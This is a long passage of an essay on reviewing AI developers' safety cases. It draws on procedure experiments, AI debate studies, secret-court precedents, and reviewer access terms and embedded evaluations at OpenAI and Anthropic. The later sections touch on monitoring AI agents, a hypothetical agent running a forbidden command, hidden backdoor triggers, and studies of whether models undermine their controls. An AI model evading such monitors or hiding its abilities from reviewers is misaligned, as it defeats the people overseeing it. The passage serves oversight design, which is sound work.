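This supports Fuller only in part. The bias was in the person who decided, not in an investigator, and every subject heard the same 50 facts, so nobody investigated anything. The result is more useful as advice on how to brief a board. A single investigator could gather the evidence, and two colleagues could present it, one for each side. Whoever spoke last also had more influence, which matters if the developer's right of reply lets it speak last.

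Diamond and Zeisel mainly objected that the "inquisitorial" condition in these experiments was sometimes a parody of continental courts, where lawyers have a larger role than the experiments gave them. They thought the best procedure might lie between the extremes the experiments compared.

People also tend to like adversarial procedure, which is a separate matter from whether it is accurate. In experiments described in Thibaut and Walker's book, students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred it. Latour (1978) tried to find out why in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*. He put 99 male undergraduates, who believed they were innocent, on trial, each under one of four procedures, while 124 other people watched. The procedures used one investigator, two investigators, court-assigned opposing attorneys, or opposing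 attorneys with the defendant choosing his own.

Defendants were significantly more satisfied than with a single investigator only when the case had two attorneys, one of them was on the defendant's side, and the defendant could freely choose that attorney. For the observers, only the number of attorneys made a significant difference. Latour thought both groups probably cared about the opportunity to present evidence.

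A board or a member of the public is in the same position as Latour's observers. His results suggest that a second person's presence would reassure them even if that person had no access to the files and contributed nothing. Adding an opponent could therefore lead people to trust a weak review more without improving it.

### The fact that only one party knew

None of these experiments let one party hide a decisive fact from everyone else. Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek ran one that did in 2000, the experiment with Mr. Wrong and his discrediting fact. It compared two procedures, according to Guerra and colleagues. In the adversarial one, the two parties controlled both the search for facts and their presentation, and a referee stayed completely passive until it was time to decide. In the inquisitorial one, the referee controlled both the search and the decision, and the parties were only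 witnesses with a stake in the outcome.

When information was private, the inquisitorial procedure revealed the fact more often and led to more accurate decisions. When information was correlated, so that Mr. Right had a clue, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

To see why a clue could matter so much, suppose a damaging record could concern any of 20 subjects and the questioner has time to explore four. Without a clue, the chance of choosing the right subject is 20%, whether the questioner is an opponent or an investigator. A clue that narrows the possibilities to five subjects raises the chance to 80%, but only if the person who has it can steer the questions. Mr. Right could do that in the adversarial procedure, but in the inquisitorial one he had to wait for a referee who might never ask about the right subject.

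The example doesn't explain why the investigator did better when nobody held a clue. The most likely explanation is that an active referee can press both parties and notice that one of them is avoiding something, while a passive referee has to leave an evasive answer unchallenged. Mr. Right could press too, but the referee may attribute that to partisanship. An active referee also has no reason to stop once the answers favour one side.

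A confidential safety case resembles the first version of the experiment much more than the second. Only the developer's staff know about the second run, and an outside opponent appointed by the board has no clue that points to it. Confidentiality can even turn correlated information into private information, because a former employee who doesn't know what the developer has claimed can't tell that their clue matters.

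This is evidence for an investigator over an opponent, but the referee in the inquisitorial procedure had complete control over the search for facts, and many reviewers don't. A reviewer who sends written questions to the developer's legal department and reads the replies is closer to the passive referee. The parties were also individuals, and a fact known to one person is harder to extract than one known to a whole testing team.

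### When nothing comes out

Sometimes neither procedure reveals the decisive fact, and the decider has to rule anyway. In Shin's model, an arbitrator should then draw a conclusion from who stayed silent. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) found that referees in the experiment did not reason this way. Referees in the adversarial procedure were also more inclined than inquisitorial referees to divide the disputed money equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts. According to Guerra and colleagues, the published version of the study reports that inquisitorial referees were more accurate when nothing was revealed, the opposite of what Shin expected.

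In the earlier example of a developer and an opponent who may each know whether a model is safe, deciding against the developer when both stay silent kept errors to 5%. Both stay silent in 40% of cases. If the decider can no longer infer anything from silence and tosses a coin in those cases, the decision is wrong in 20% of all cases. The investigator in that example is wrong equally often, so the adversarial procedure loses its whole advantage.

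An equal split between the two sides can be dangerous in a safety review. If the developer and the opponent are both confident but neither has decisive evidence, the board may well approve the release with half of the restrictions that the opponent wanted. This feels fair to both sides, but if the model can do multi-day research unaided, the compromise doesn't make it any less capable.

People misjudge silence outside mock trials too. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the theory that companies will voluntarily disclose the quality of their products because customers will assume the worst about any company that doesn't. In the laboratory, receivers were not sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing, and senders took advantage of this by withholding some of what they knew. The problem slowly went away when the experimenters told everyone after each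 round what the senders had withheld.

A board that reviews safety cases gets hardly any feedback of this kind. It may approve five cases and never learn what any of them left out, so experience will not make it more sceptical. A written rule would work better than the members' judgement. If the rule is that the developer loses whenever it can't produce a complete register of test runs, the board doesn't have to work out what a gap in the register means.

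### What the contest costs

Guerra and colleagues measured spending and behaviour more closely than accuracy. They recruited 234 subjects from two universities in Lausanne to play doctors and patients in a malpractice dispute. The doctor first decided whether to pay for careful treatment, which cut the chance of harm from 50% to 10%. If harm occurred, the two sides went to court over 100 units of money and each chose how much to spend on the case. In some rounds they could try to settle first.

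This experiment represented the judge as a head start for the party in the right, which was either a careful doctor or the patient of a careless one. The head start was worth 20 units of spending in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one. The party in the right could win even if it spent less than the other side, as long as the difference was smaller than the head start.

Without the option to settle, each litigant spent an average of 53.1 units in the adversarial version and 40.6 in the inquisitorial one. The theory had predicted 40 and 15, so litigants overspent in both, and the inquisitorial procedure reduced spending by only half as much as predicted. After a failed attempt to settle, average spending rose to 74.6 and 50.9, perhaps because litigants were annoyed or because the toughest bargainers were the ones who ended up in court.

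Careful doctors won more often in the inquisitorial version, and careless ones less often. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because the experimenters gave the judge's larger contribution to the party who deserved to win, whereas a real investigator can favour the wrong side. The finding on spending is more reliable. It suggests that a developer and an opponent would spend a good deal of money and staff time cancelling out each other's efforts.

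The parties settled more often in the adversarial version (51% of disputes) than in the inquisitorial one (43.5%), which raises a concern about using opponents in a safety review. Settling a malpractice case saves everyone trouble, but an opponent in a safety review who drops an objection in return for a small concession from the developer may be endangering people who had no part in the agreement. The terms of appointment should therefore require the opponent to report every objection to the board, including any that the developer has persuaded them to drop.

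### Two experts who both know the answer

An opponent does much better in experiments where both sides have the facts. In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) gave subjects a minute to solve each of several math problems with two possible answers, and paid or charged them 50 cents depending on whether they were right. Before each problem, the experimenters showed the correct answer to two other subjects, the "experts". One expert benefited if the listeners answered correctly, and the other benefited if they answered incorrectly. Each expert announced an answer, and the listeners didn't know which one to trust.

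The listeners did better than a control group who worked alone, although in theory they should have ignored both experts. The improvement came from the cases in which both experts told the truth, since the listeners sensibly assumed that two opposed experts who agreed were probably right. Listeners also did better when the experts exchanged reasons, even though the experts in that version always disagreed. A penalty for lying or a threat of verification often made the experts more honest and improved the decisions further. Small penalties could work as well as large ones, and adding a small penalty made the threat of verification much more effective.

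The listeners' rule depends on each expert having seen the answer. If a developer says it ran its suite once and an appointed opponent agrees, the board should ask how the opponent knows, because an opponent who is only repeating what the developer told them adds no confirmation.

AI researchers have tested the same idea, which they call debate, as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues gave human debaters a long passage and a hard question about it. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which the judge hears a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise.

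Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter. About half of the errors in consultancy occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, while nearly half of those in debate came from a mistake by the honest debater. This suggests that greater skill would make a single adviser more dangerous and a debate more reliable. A comparison with weaker AI debaters also supported this.

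In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks with AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the researchers assigned the adviser a side at random. But debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. The researchers also let the debaters and the adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to the position of a developer that believes in its own safety case. Judges still accepted wrong answers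 less often in debate than in consultancy.

All three studies used models far weaker than today's, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest. In a later experiment without hidden texts, Salman Rahman and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) had people with strong prior beliefs judge disputed factual claims on subjects such as COVID-19. Debate between two AI systems again led to more accurate judgements than a single AI adviser, by up to about 10%.

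Consultancy is a fair imitation of a one-sided review, so these results support adding an opponent, but they don't settle the matter. In the experiments with a hidden text, both debaters had read all of it, so if one left out an important sentence, the other could quote it. An outside opponent of a safety case has read only the passages that the developer handed over. To test that situation, researchers would have to let one debater delete pages before giving the text to the other. Without such a test, the experiments are good evidence for an opponent who can see everything the developer sees, for example on whether the conclusion follows from an agreed set of test results, but they offer almost no support for relying on an opponent to discover that a result is missing.

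### How private facts become correlated

The answer therefore depends on whether anyone outside the developer's control has some independent information. In the experiment by Block and his colleagues, a clue was enough to reverse the result, so an opponent doesn't need proof. Reviewers could look for clues in at least three places.

The developer's staff are the most obvious source of information, since more than one employee usually knows any fact that a company keeps private. Suppose five engineers know about the second run, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it in a confidential interview. A reviewer who interviews all five has a 67% chance of hearing about it, compared with 20% for a reviewer who interviews only one. This assumes that the engineers decide independently, which may not hold if management warns them beforehand.

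Who does the interviewing also matters. Sheppard and Vidmar (1980), in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, showed students a film of a fight and had other students, acting as lawyers, interview them about it. When the witnesses testified a week later, those interviewed by a partisan lawyer tended to slant their testimony towards that lawyer's client, and this influenced people who judged the case without knowing about the interview. The effect depended on the lawyer's personality, and partisans who scored low on a measure of manipulativeness often ended up with testimony that hurt their own client. A neutral reviewer should therefore interview staff first and give the opponent a full record to use in deciding what to ask next. The reviewer should also ask whether the developer's own lawyers have already spoken to the staff.

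The second place to look is records held by third parties. A second run may not be visible in a monthly computing bill, but a cloud provider's list of individual jobs could show a burst of activity on a weekend when, according to the safety case, no testing took place. The list wouldn't show what the developer ran or how the model scored, but the opponent could then demand the output of those jobs. The reviewer has to get these records directly from whoever holds them, as auditors do when they confirm a bank balance.

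Unlike the other two methods, the reviewer's own tests can make a hidden fact unnecessary as well as point to it. If the model succeeded even once on a long project, that would settle the matter whether or not anyone found the second run. If it only came close, the reviewer would know to ask whether the developer had tried similar tools and what happened. Tests are probably the most dependable of the three for finding out what a model can do, since nobody has to talk and no outside company has to cooperate. They can't show what happened in the past, such as whether employees ignored an alarm in March.

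A small penalty for false statements would make all these clues more valuable, if the result from Boudreau and McCubbins carries over. The developer would attest that its list of test runs is complete, and the reviewer would check part of the list against staff interviews or outside records without saying in advance which part.

The order of appointment also matters. A board could begin with an investigator who has the authority to question staff and run tests, then bring in an opponent once there is a clue to pursue or agreed evidence to argue about. If the board appoints the opponent first, it will be paying someone to ask questions before anyone knows which ones to ask.

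## How courts decide when one side is absent

Judges often have to rule before the person who would object knows there is a case. A bank that wants to freeze a suspected fraudster's accounts can't warn him, because he would move the money, and the FBI can't tell a suspected spy that it wants to tap her phone. Courts have tried to make up for the missing party by requiring the applicant to disclose facts that hurt its own case, giving the judge specialist staff, and appointing someone with a security clearance to argue against the applicant.

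### Making the applicant argue against itself

In England, anyone who asks for an order without notifying the other side owes the court "full and frank disclosure". The applicant must tell the judge every material fact, including the damaging ones, and point out the defences the absent person would probably raise. The judge decides what is material, so an applicant can't excuse an omission by saying it seemed unimportant. The duty also covers facts the applicant would have discovered by making proper inquiries.

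The main penalty for a serious omission is losing the order. A court will often cancel it even if the applicant could have obtained it with full disclosure, although the court can make a new one if the omission was innocent. The applicant may also have to pay legal costs and compensate the absent person. Someone who knowingly lies in a sworn statement can go to prison for contempt of court.

American lawyers normally need not volunteer facts that hurt their client, but when they appear alone they have a duty similar to the English one. Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, the template for most states' rules of conduct, requires a lawyer in an ex parte proceeding to disclose all the material facts *known to the lawyer* that the court needs for an informed decision. A lawyer who breaks the rule faces professional discipline. But if five engineers know about the second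 run of the invented developer's task suite and the company's lawyer doesn't, the lawyer can comply without mentioning it, whereas the English duty would require the company to ask the engineers.

The Court of Appeal's *RA & Anor (R, on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2026) describes how an organisation misled a court in this way. A data breach at Britain's Ministry of Defence had exposed Afghans who had applied to move to the UK. To protect them from the Taliban, a court order kept the breach secret for almost two years, and some of their legal claims went ahead partly in secret. The ministry repeatedly asked for more time to produce its secret evidence. Officials who knew why the work was late did not tell the colleagues who instructed the ministry's lawyers, so the lawyers gave the judge a misleading explanation three times in about five weeks.

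An official discovered the problem while preparing one of the sworn statements that the judge, Mr Justice Swift, had demanded. Swift called the civil servants "entirely reckless" and ordered the ministry to pay costs on a punitive basis. He also ordered it to support every later request for more time, in any such case, with a civil servant's signed statement. The Court of Appeal held that he had no power to make orders in cases not before him, but by then the ministry had produced about 40 sworn statements.

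The sworn statement worked because one person had to find out what had happened before signing it. An AI developer's attestation should be made the same way, and the signer should list the teams they asked, because "to the best of my knowledge" means little if an executive hasn't asked anyone.

Even a well-drafted duty deters an applicant only if omissions tend to be discovered. If hiding the second run would earn the developer $10 million through an earlier release, and discovery would cost it $40 million, hiding the run is profitable when the chance of discovery is below 25%. In a freezing case the chance is probably much higher, because the court holds a second hearing, often within a couple of weeks, and the account holder brings their own records and has a strong motive to find mistakes. A confidential safety review has no second hearing of this kind.

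### A specialist court that relied on the FBI's word

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court also usually hears only the government's side. It rules on national-security wiretaps and searches, for which the government must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Its judges are experienced federal judges, and its staff lawyers read a draft of each application and question the Justice Department about it. An order against a US citizen or resident lasts up to 90 days, and the court can renew it. The target of an ordinary criminal wiretap may be able to challenge it later, but most of this court's orders have never faced an opponent.

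In November 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded with the Woods Procedures, under which an agent keeps a file with a document supporting each factual statement in an application. The agent and a supervisor both sign a form confirming that they checked it. The file stays with the FBI, and the court relies on the government's declaration that the facts are sound.

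This system failed badly in the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Horowitz, the Justice Department's Inspector General, testified to the Senate that the first of four applications contained 7 significant inaccuracies and omissions, and that the total had reached 17 by the last (*DOJ OIG FISA Report*, 2019). The allegation that Page was coordinating with Russia over the election rested entirely on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI information that cast serious doubt on those reports. The investigators didn't pass it on to the Justice Department, and the three renewal applications left it out.

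All four applications also omitted that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told it about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The Washington Times (2019) reported that an FBI lawyer doctored evidence to get a renewal. Horowitz found no evidence of intentional misconduct by the case agents, but they didn't give him satisfactory explanations.

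He then examined whether the problem was more widespread. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gives the final results, shown here with those of the other checks.

| Check | Applications | What the checkers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector General's review of the Page case, 2019 | 4 | Errors and omissions, using records from across the government | 17 significant ones by the last application |
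| Inspector General's file check, March 2020 | 29 | Whether the file supported each statement | 4 files missing; apparent errors or weak support in all the other 25, about 20 each |
| Government's follow-up for the court, 2020 | The same 29 | Whether any FBI record supported each statement | 209 errors in 27 applications, 4 of them material |
| FBI inventory of files, 2020 | More than 7,000 | Whether a complete file existed | At least 183 missing or incomplete |

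In the 29 applications, the Inspector General found another 209 statements that the files did not support, although the FBI later found support for them elsewhere. ABA Journal's *FBI secret wiretap applications had errors and made assertions lacking factual backup* reports that FBI officials didn't know whether three of the four missing files had ever existed.

Most of the 209 errors were small, such as wrong dates. But the Justice Department, which had submitted the applications, decided which errors were material and concluded that none undermined probable cause. The Inspector General took no position on either point. He had also chosen the 29 applications by judgement instead of at random, so his error rate may not hold for other applications.

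In his file check, the Inspector General compared each application only with its own file. He didn't look for relevant facts that the FBI had left out, which had been the worst problem in the Page case. The sample therefore shows that careless paperwork was common, but not how often the FBI left out something as serious as the doubts about Steele's reports in other applications.

File checks can still catch some omissions. One application stated that the target had expressed support for an organisation but left out that the target had made the remarks to provoke the police. The FBI's supporting evidence included that context. In the invented safety case, however, no supporting document would lead a reviewer to the second run.

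The court's staff could question weak reasoning in an application, but they couldn't read interview notes that the FBI had kept from the Justice Department's own lawyers. Horowitz found the omissions because his team examined over a million documents and conducted more than 170 interviews. Expertise would have helped the court very little without similar access.

Occasional reviews by the FBI and the Justice Department between 2014 and 2019 had already found 390 issues in 39 of 42 applications, the NZ Herald reported, but the Inspector General concluded that neither organization had made full use of these reviews. Outside checks were rare. The Inspector General's audit covered 29 applications out of 3,399 of the same kind over five years. If his audit had been the only check, an agent's application would have had less than a 1% chance of being audited, and the penalty for an omission would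 have had to be more than 100 times its benefit to deter it.

### Opponents with security clearance

British courts can appoint a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, to oppose the government in secret. In a closed material procedure, the judge may rely on evidence that one party never sees. The special advocate reads this evidence, argues for more of it to be disclosed and challenges the rest. The system began in 1997 with immigration cases involving national security, and a 2013 Act extended it to civil claims in the higher courts. *Al-Libi v Home Office* (Chamberlain, 2026), a High Court judgment, explains that special advocates represent the excluded person's interests but are not responsible to that person and take no instructions from them.

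The advocate can talk freely with the excluded person until seeing the secret material, but after that needs permission to ask them anything. The excluded person can still send written information, but doesn't know what would be useful. Suppose the secret evidence places them at a meeting in Leeds on 3 March. They may have been in hospital that day, but the advocate can't ask where they were without revealing the date.

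The UK government's *Closed material procedure* (2024) describes an informal arrangement, in use since 2016, that lets advocates send a proposed question directly to the government's lawyers, who can agree to it without going to court. This saves time but shows the other side what the advocate is thinking about. The government has accepted that court rules should recognise a separate confidential channel for some messages.

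Some of the first detainees refused to deal with their special advocates because the ministers' chief legal advisers had appointed the advocates. After a parliamentary committee recommended a change in 2005, excluded people almost always chose their own advocate from a list of cleared lawyers.

In April 2024, 25 of the advocates, most of those in practice in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments until the government fixed the system. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), they lacked proper support, especially in Northern Ireland, and their pay scale hadn't changed since 2001. The government had also gone a year and a half without responding to an official review by Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, who had called some of his 20 recommendations urgent.

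The government responded in May 2024, stressing Ouseley's conclusions that the closed procedure was meeting its objectives and that most of the fears about it had not come true. It agreed to propose several rule changes, including one to let advocates file their own secret grounds of challenge, but refused to let them attend settlement talks. In *Washed-up* (2024), McCullough, an experienced special advocate, called the response underwhelming.

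Ouseley and the advocates could both be right. The procedure may let courts hear cases that they otherwise couldn't, while leaving the excluded person with an overstretched lawyer. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) counts 13 applications to use the procedure in 2024–25 and 16 court declarations allowing it, some on earlier applications, but doesn't record how often an advocate changed the result. It now lists individual cases, as Ouseley recommended. The ministry took about 20 months to publish the previous year's report.

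Rachel Toney, a special advocate, represented the interests of two Guantanamo Bay detainees who each claimed that British intelligence had been complicit in their torture. After the first case settled in July 2025, she used her files and notes from it to argue that the government's document searches in the second case were too narrow. In December the judge ruled in her favour on the scope of disclosure.

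The intelligence services wanted the first set of files back. Toney asked to keep them for one more hearing and said she might apply to the judge. A lawyer for the Secret Intelligence Service responded by raising the possibility of reporting her to her vetting officer or professional regulator. On 20 January 2026, government staff, including one from the office that is supposed to support special advocates, went to her office while she was out, took the files from her safe and deleted a folder from her secure laptop.

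The head of the government's legal profession later apologised for "a collective failure", and the files went back to Toney in February. Chamberlain found that the demand was urgent directly because she had used the files. He declined to find that the intelligence officers had acted improperly, because they believed she was using the files for a purpose the rules didn't allow. He partly agreed with them on the law, and held that an advocate needs permission from the court or the government to use secret documents from one case in another. But he noted that advocates had previously used what they learned in one case to expose a failure to disclose evidence in another, and said he didn't intend to stop this.

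An advocate who has worked on an earlier case can have the kind of independent clue that made opponents useful in Block and his colleagues' experiment. Without such a clue, an advocate can make a misleading account more credible. In the Afghan case, the special advocates accepted the ministry's explanation for its December delay, and Swift gave their consent significant weight. They did better in January, when they objected to a further delay and asked for the hearing at which Swift demanded sworn statements.

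A 2015 law lets the US surveillance court appoint an amicus, an outsider with a security clearance who assists the court. The court normally has to consider appointing one when an application raises a new or significant question of law, and it may do so in other cases. The Page applications depended mainly on facts, and no amicus opposed them. After the Inspector General's 2019 report, the court appointed David Kris, a former Justice Department official, to assess the FBI's proposed reforms. Commentators then called for amici to have a larger role, and the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020) cites one such proposal.

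An amicus in the Page case could have asked what Steele's source had told the FBI, or whether Page had ever helped another agency. These are fairly obvious questions for someone whose job is to doubt the application. But an amicus who could only read the application and comment on it would have been missing the same facts as the judge.

Courts don't always see a need for an opponent when evidence is secret. A judge in Northern Ireland held that the public inquiry into the Omagh bombing did not need special advocates for the victims' families in its closed hearings. According to Irish Legal News' *NI High Court*, he reasoned that an inquiry isn't adversarial, and that the families could suggest lines of inquiry and would receive summaries of secret material where possible. This is a reasonable model for a safety review led by an investigator, provided outsiders know enough about the safety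 case to suggest useful lines of inquiry.

### What carries over to a safety review

A duty to disclose unfavourable evidence would be easy to write into the terms of a review. Horowitz recommended that the FBI's request form require agents to identify any information that tends to disprove the allegation or casts doubt on a source. The terms of a review could likewise require a developer to list every result that counts against its claim, including results that a proper search of its own records would reveal. The duty should continue after approval. The Page applications became less accurate with each renewal, partly because the FBI kept learning things that weakened its case and didn't reconsider what it had already told the court.

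Later file checks can also be used in safety case audits, if the checkers can look outside the file. A second team could pick a few of the developer's claims at random, confirm the supporting documents, and then search the test register and interview staff for contrary evidence. The developer shouldn't decide which errors are material.

The board could also appoint an opponent with full access and a right to question the developer's staff directly. The opponent should talk to former employees and rival experts before opening the confidential material, while still free to speak. They should be able to keep their notes for later reviews of the same developer, with the regulator or another third party holding the files. Toney's experience suggests settling the rules for the notes at the start, before the opponent has used them to win an argument.

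A court can hold a party that misleads it in contempt, but a private reviewer can't. A developer that misleads a reviewer may have broken a contract, but its executives don't risk prison for that alone unless a law makes it an offence. The reviewer can withdraw approval, much as a court cancels an order. This could hurt a company that runs the model on its own computers, but would achieve little if the developer had already published the model for anyone to download.

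The review also lacks an appeal process. A developer that fails can complain to the board or look for another reviewer, but when a developer wrongly passes, the people at risk usually cannot challenge the decision and may not know that a review took place. The terms of appointment could give the opponent a right to take the dispute to a regulator, if one has the power to decide it.

A real client is the hardest thing to replace. A special advocate can first hear the excluded person's own account, but the people an AI model might harm can't say what happened inside the company. A client can also object when the procedure goes wrong. After officials took files from Toney's safe, the detainee's ordinary lawyers argued in court that the search was unlawful. If a developer took back an appointed opponent's notes, people outside the review might never hear about it.

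## What reviewers of AI developers may see, and who decides

An appointed opponent's notes are worth keeping only if the developer has let the opponent read something important. A court can order a party to produce more material, but an AI company usually decides for itself which models, files and employees an outsider may see, and it sets these terms in a separate contract with each reviewer. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised reviewers roughly the access that employees have, but OpenAI's contracts since then give reviewers less.

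### Seeing into the model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three parts of access: what the reviewer can do with the model, what the developer tells the reviewer about it, and how long the reviewer has.

With black-box access, the reviewer sends the model queries and reads the answers. The reviewer may get more than an ordinary customer does, such as versions saved partway through training (checkpoints), a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR had this kind of access for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Grey-box access also lets the reviewer see some of the model's internal numbers and train it further on the reviewer's own data. With white-box access, the reviewer can read and alter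 everything inside the model while it runs.

Suppose an AI agent types a forbidden command in one run out of 1,000. A black-box reviewer who repeats the run 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing the command at least once. A grey-box reviewer needs only one run, because they can look up the probability the model gives to that command at that point. Further training can help reveal an ability that a model has but doesn't show in the test. If a few dozen examples are enough to bring the ability out, it was probably there already.

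Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into three access levels. Each level includes what the one before it offers.

| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, raw reasoning, safety filters on or off | Training topics, list and performance of safeguards, the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Further training on the reviewer's data, probabilities of each output, responses of the safety filters | Detailed methods behind the developer's tests, settings for the model's tools | At least 20 working days |
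| AL3 | All internal activity, direct access to the safety filters | Full internal test reports and transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

These levels describe only what a reviewer sees, unlike the AI Assurance Levels for audits, which also describe how much confidence to place in a conclusion. The 20 days come from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code leaves the meaning of "appropriate" fairly open. As Charnock and colleagues note, two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

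In January 2026 they knew of no developer that had allowed a review longer than 20 days, and of no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model. Reviews lasting months have since become possible, at least for a few organisations.

The scheme is much less helpful with the invented developer's second run. At AL1, the developer would state whether any of its own tests gave conflicting results. At AL3, it would hand over full test reports, which would include the second run if someone had written it up and the developer chose to count it. At every level, the reviewer relies on what the developer provides in response to its questions. No level lets the reviewer search the company's messages or talk to its staff, which is reasonable because the scheme covers tests of what a model can do. But checking whether a safety case is complete requires broad access to the company as well as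 deep access to the model.

Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access doesn't make up for the lack of another. A reviewer with the whole training dataset can still miss a hidden trigger that white-box methods would find. The same surely applies to access to staff and messages, since a reviewer couldn't learn from the model's internals that an engineer had objected to the test suite.

### Protecting secrets on both sides

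Developers worry that outside reviewers will reveal their methods to a competitor. Reviewers who work for several companies may do so without noticing. Most of the precautions that Charnock and colleagues list are common in other industries: accounts that expire, supervised reading rooms, confidentiality agreements, and logs of every file a visitor opens. Reviewers can also query a model remotely, so that its weights, the numbers that make up the model, never leave the developer's servers.

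OpenAI used several of these in a pilot with METR and Redwood in July and August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises".

These precautions can also expose what a reviewer needs to keep secret, including the test tasks, which a developer could train its next model to pass. A reviewer's suspicions are at least as sensitive. If the developer logs every search on a laptop it owns, it can see that the reviewer is looking for a second run of the task suite and talk to the engineers before the reviewer does. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, but a reviewer who wants to check part of a register without revealing which part would be better off if a third party kept the log and opened it only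 after a suspected leak.

Secure computation could protect both the developer's model and the reviewer's tests. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer loads the model, the reviewer loads the tests, and only the scores come out. Charnock and colleagues caution that enclaves currently need all parties to be online together, and that privacy tools of this kind still have to become more efficient at large computations.

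A simpler technique would help the reviewer check that the developer's register of test runs is complete. Each night the developer computes a short digital fingerprint of the register and sends it to the reviewer. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the runs, but if someone later deletes a run, the register will no longer match the fingerprint. This protects only runs that were entered in the register, so the reviewer would still need a way to check that engineers can't run the test suite without leaving an entry.

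### What the companies promised and what they signed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the developer for weeks or months. Under his plan, they would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models behave as intended (Engadget, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

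Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's", including direct conversations with staff, though many details were still undecided. In October, Anthropic also gave METR employee-level access, CNA reported.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with four AI research organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares two of these agreements with the summer pilot and the Accenture deal. Most of the details come from the reviewers' own announcements: Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with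 OpenAI*. The details of Apollo's limits come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents | Whether models try to undermine their alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect it | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Models, safeguards, and whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments |
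| Time | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Long term; both companies plan to invest over five years |
| Models and records | Internal code, documents and monitor settings | Code, training data and records, checkpoints; only for agreed models, periods and claims | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | "Comparable to an employee's" |
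| Staff | Interviews with about a dozen | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers who can provide context | Direct conversations |
| Publication | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and the reviewers couldn't disclose the redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can limit the evidence in them, and Apollo can explain the effect | Own report; OpenAI can request redactions; nothing about internal-only models | No standards yet |

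The pilot's researchers wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI, and the public learned that they had found weaknesses. Apollo and Transluce have terms that let them inform readers better, because both can say how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. This list is close to the list of unchecked claims that sceptics of confidential review would want.

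The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models is a serious restriction. The invented developer's claim concerns multi-day research, and a model that can do such research would probably be used inside the company for months before customers could use it. Under these terms, Transluce could test that model but could report its findings only to OpenAI. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, a group of OpenAI Foundation directors, so at least someone besides the staff who ran the tests will read it.

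METR's agreement covers only OpenAI's largest training run by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Within that run, METR can choose what to look for and how, using the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two sides have not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

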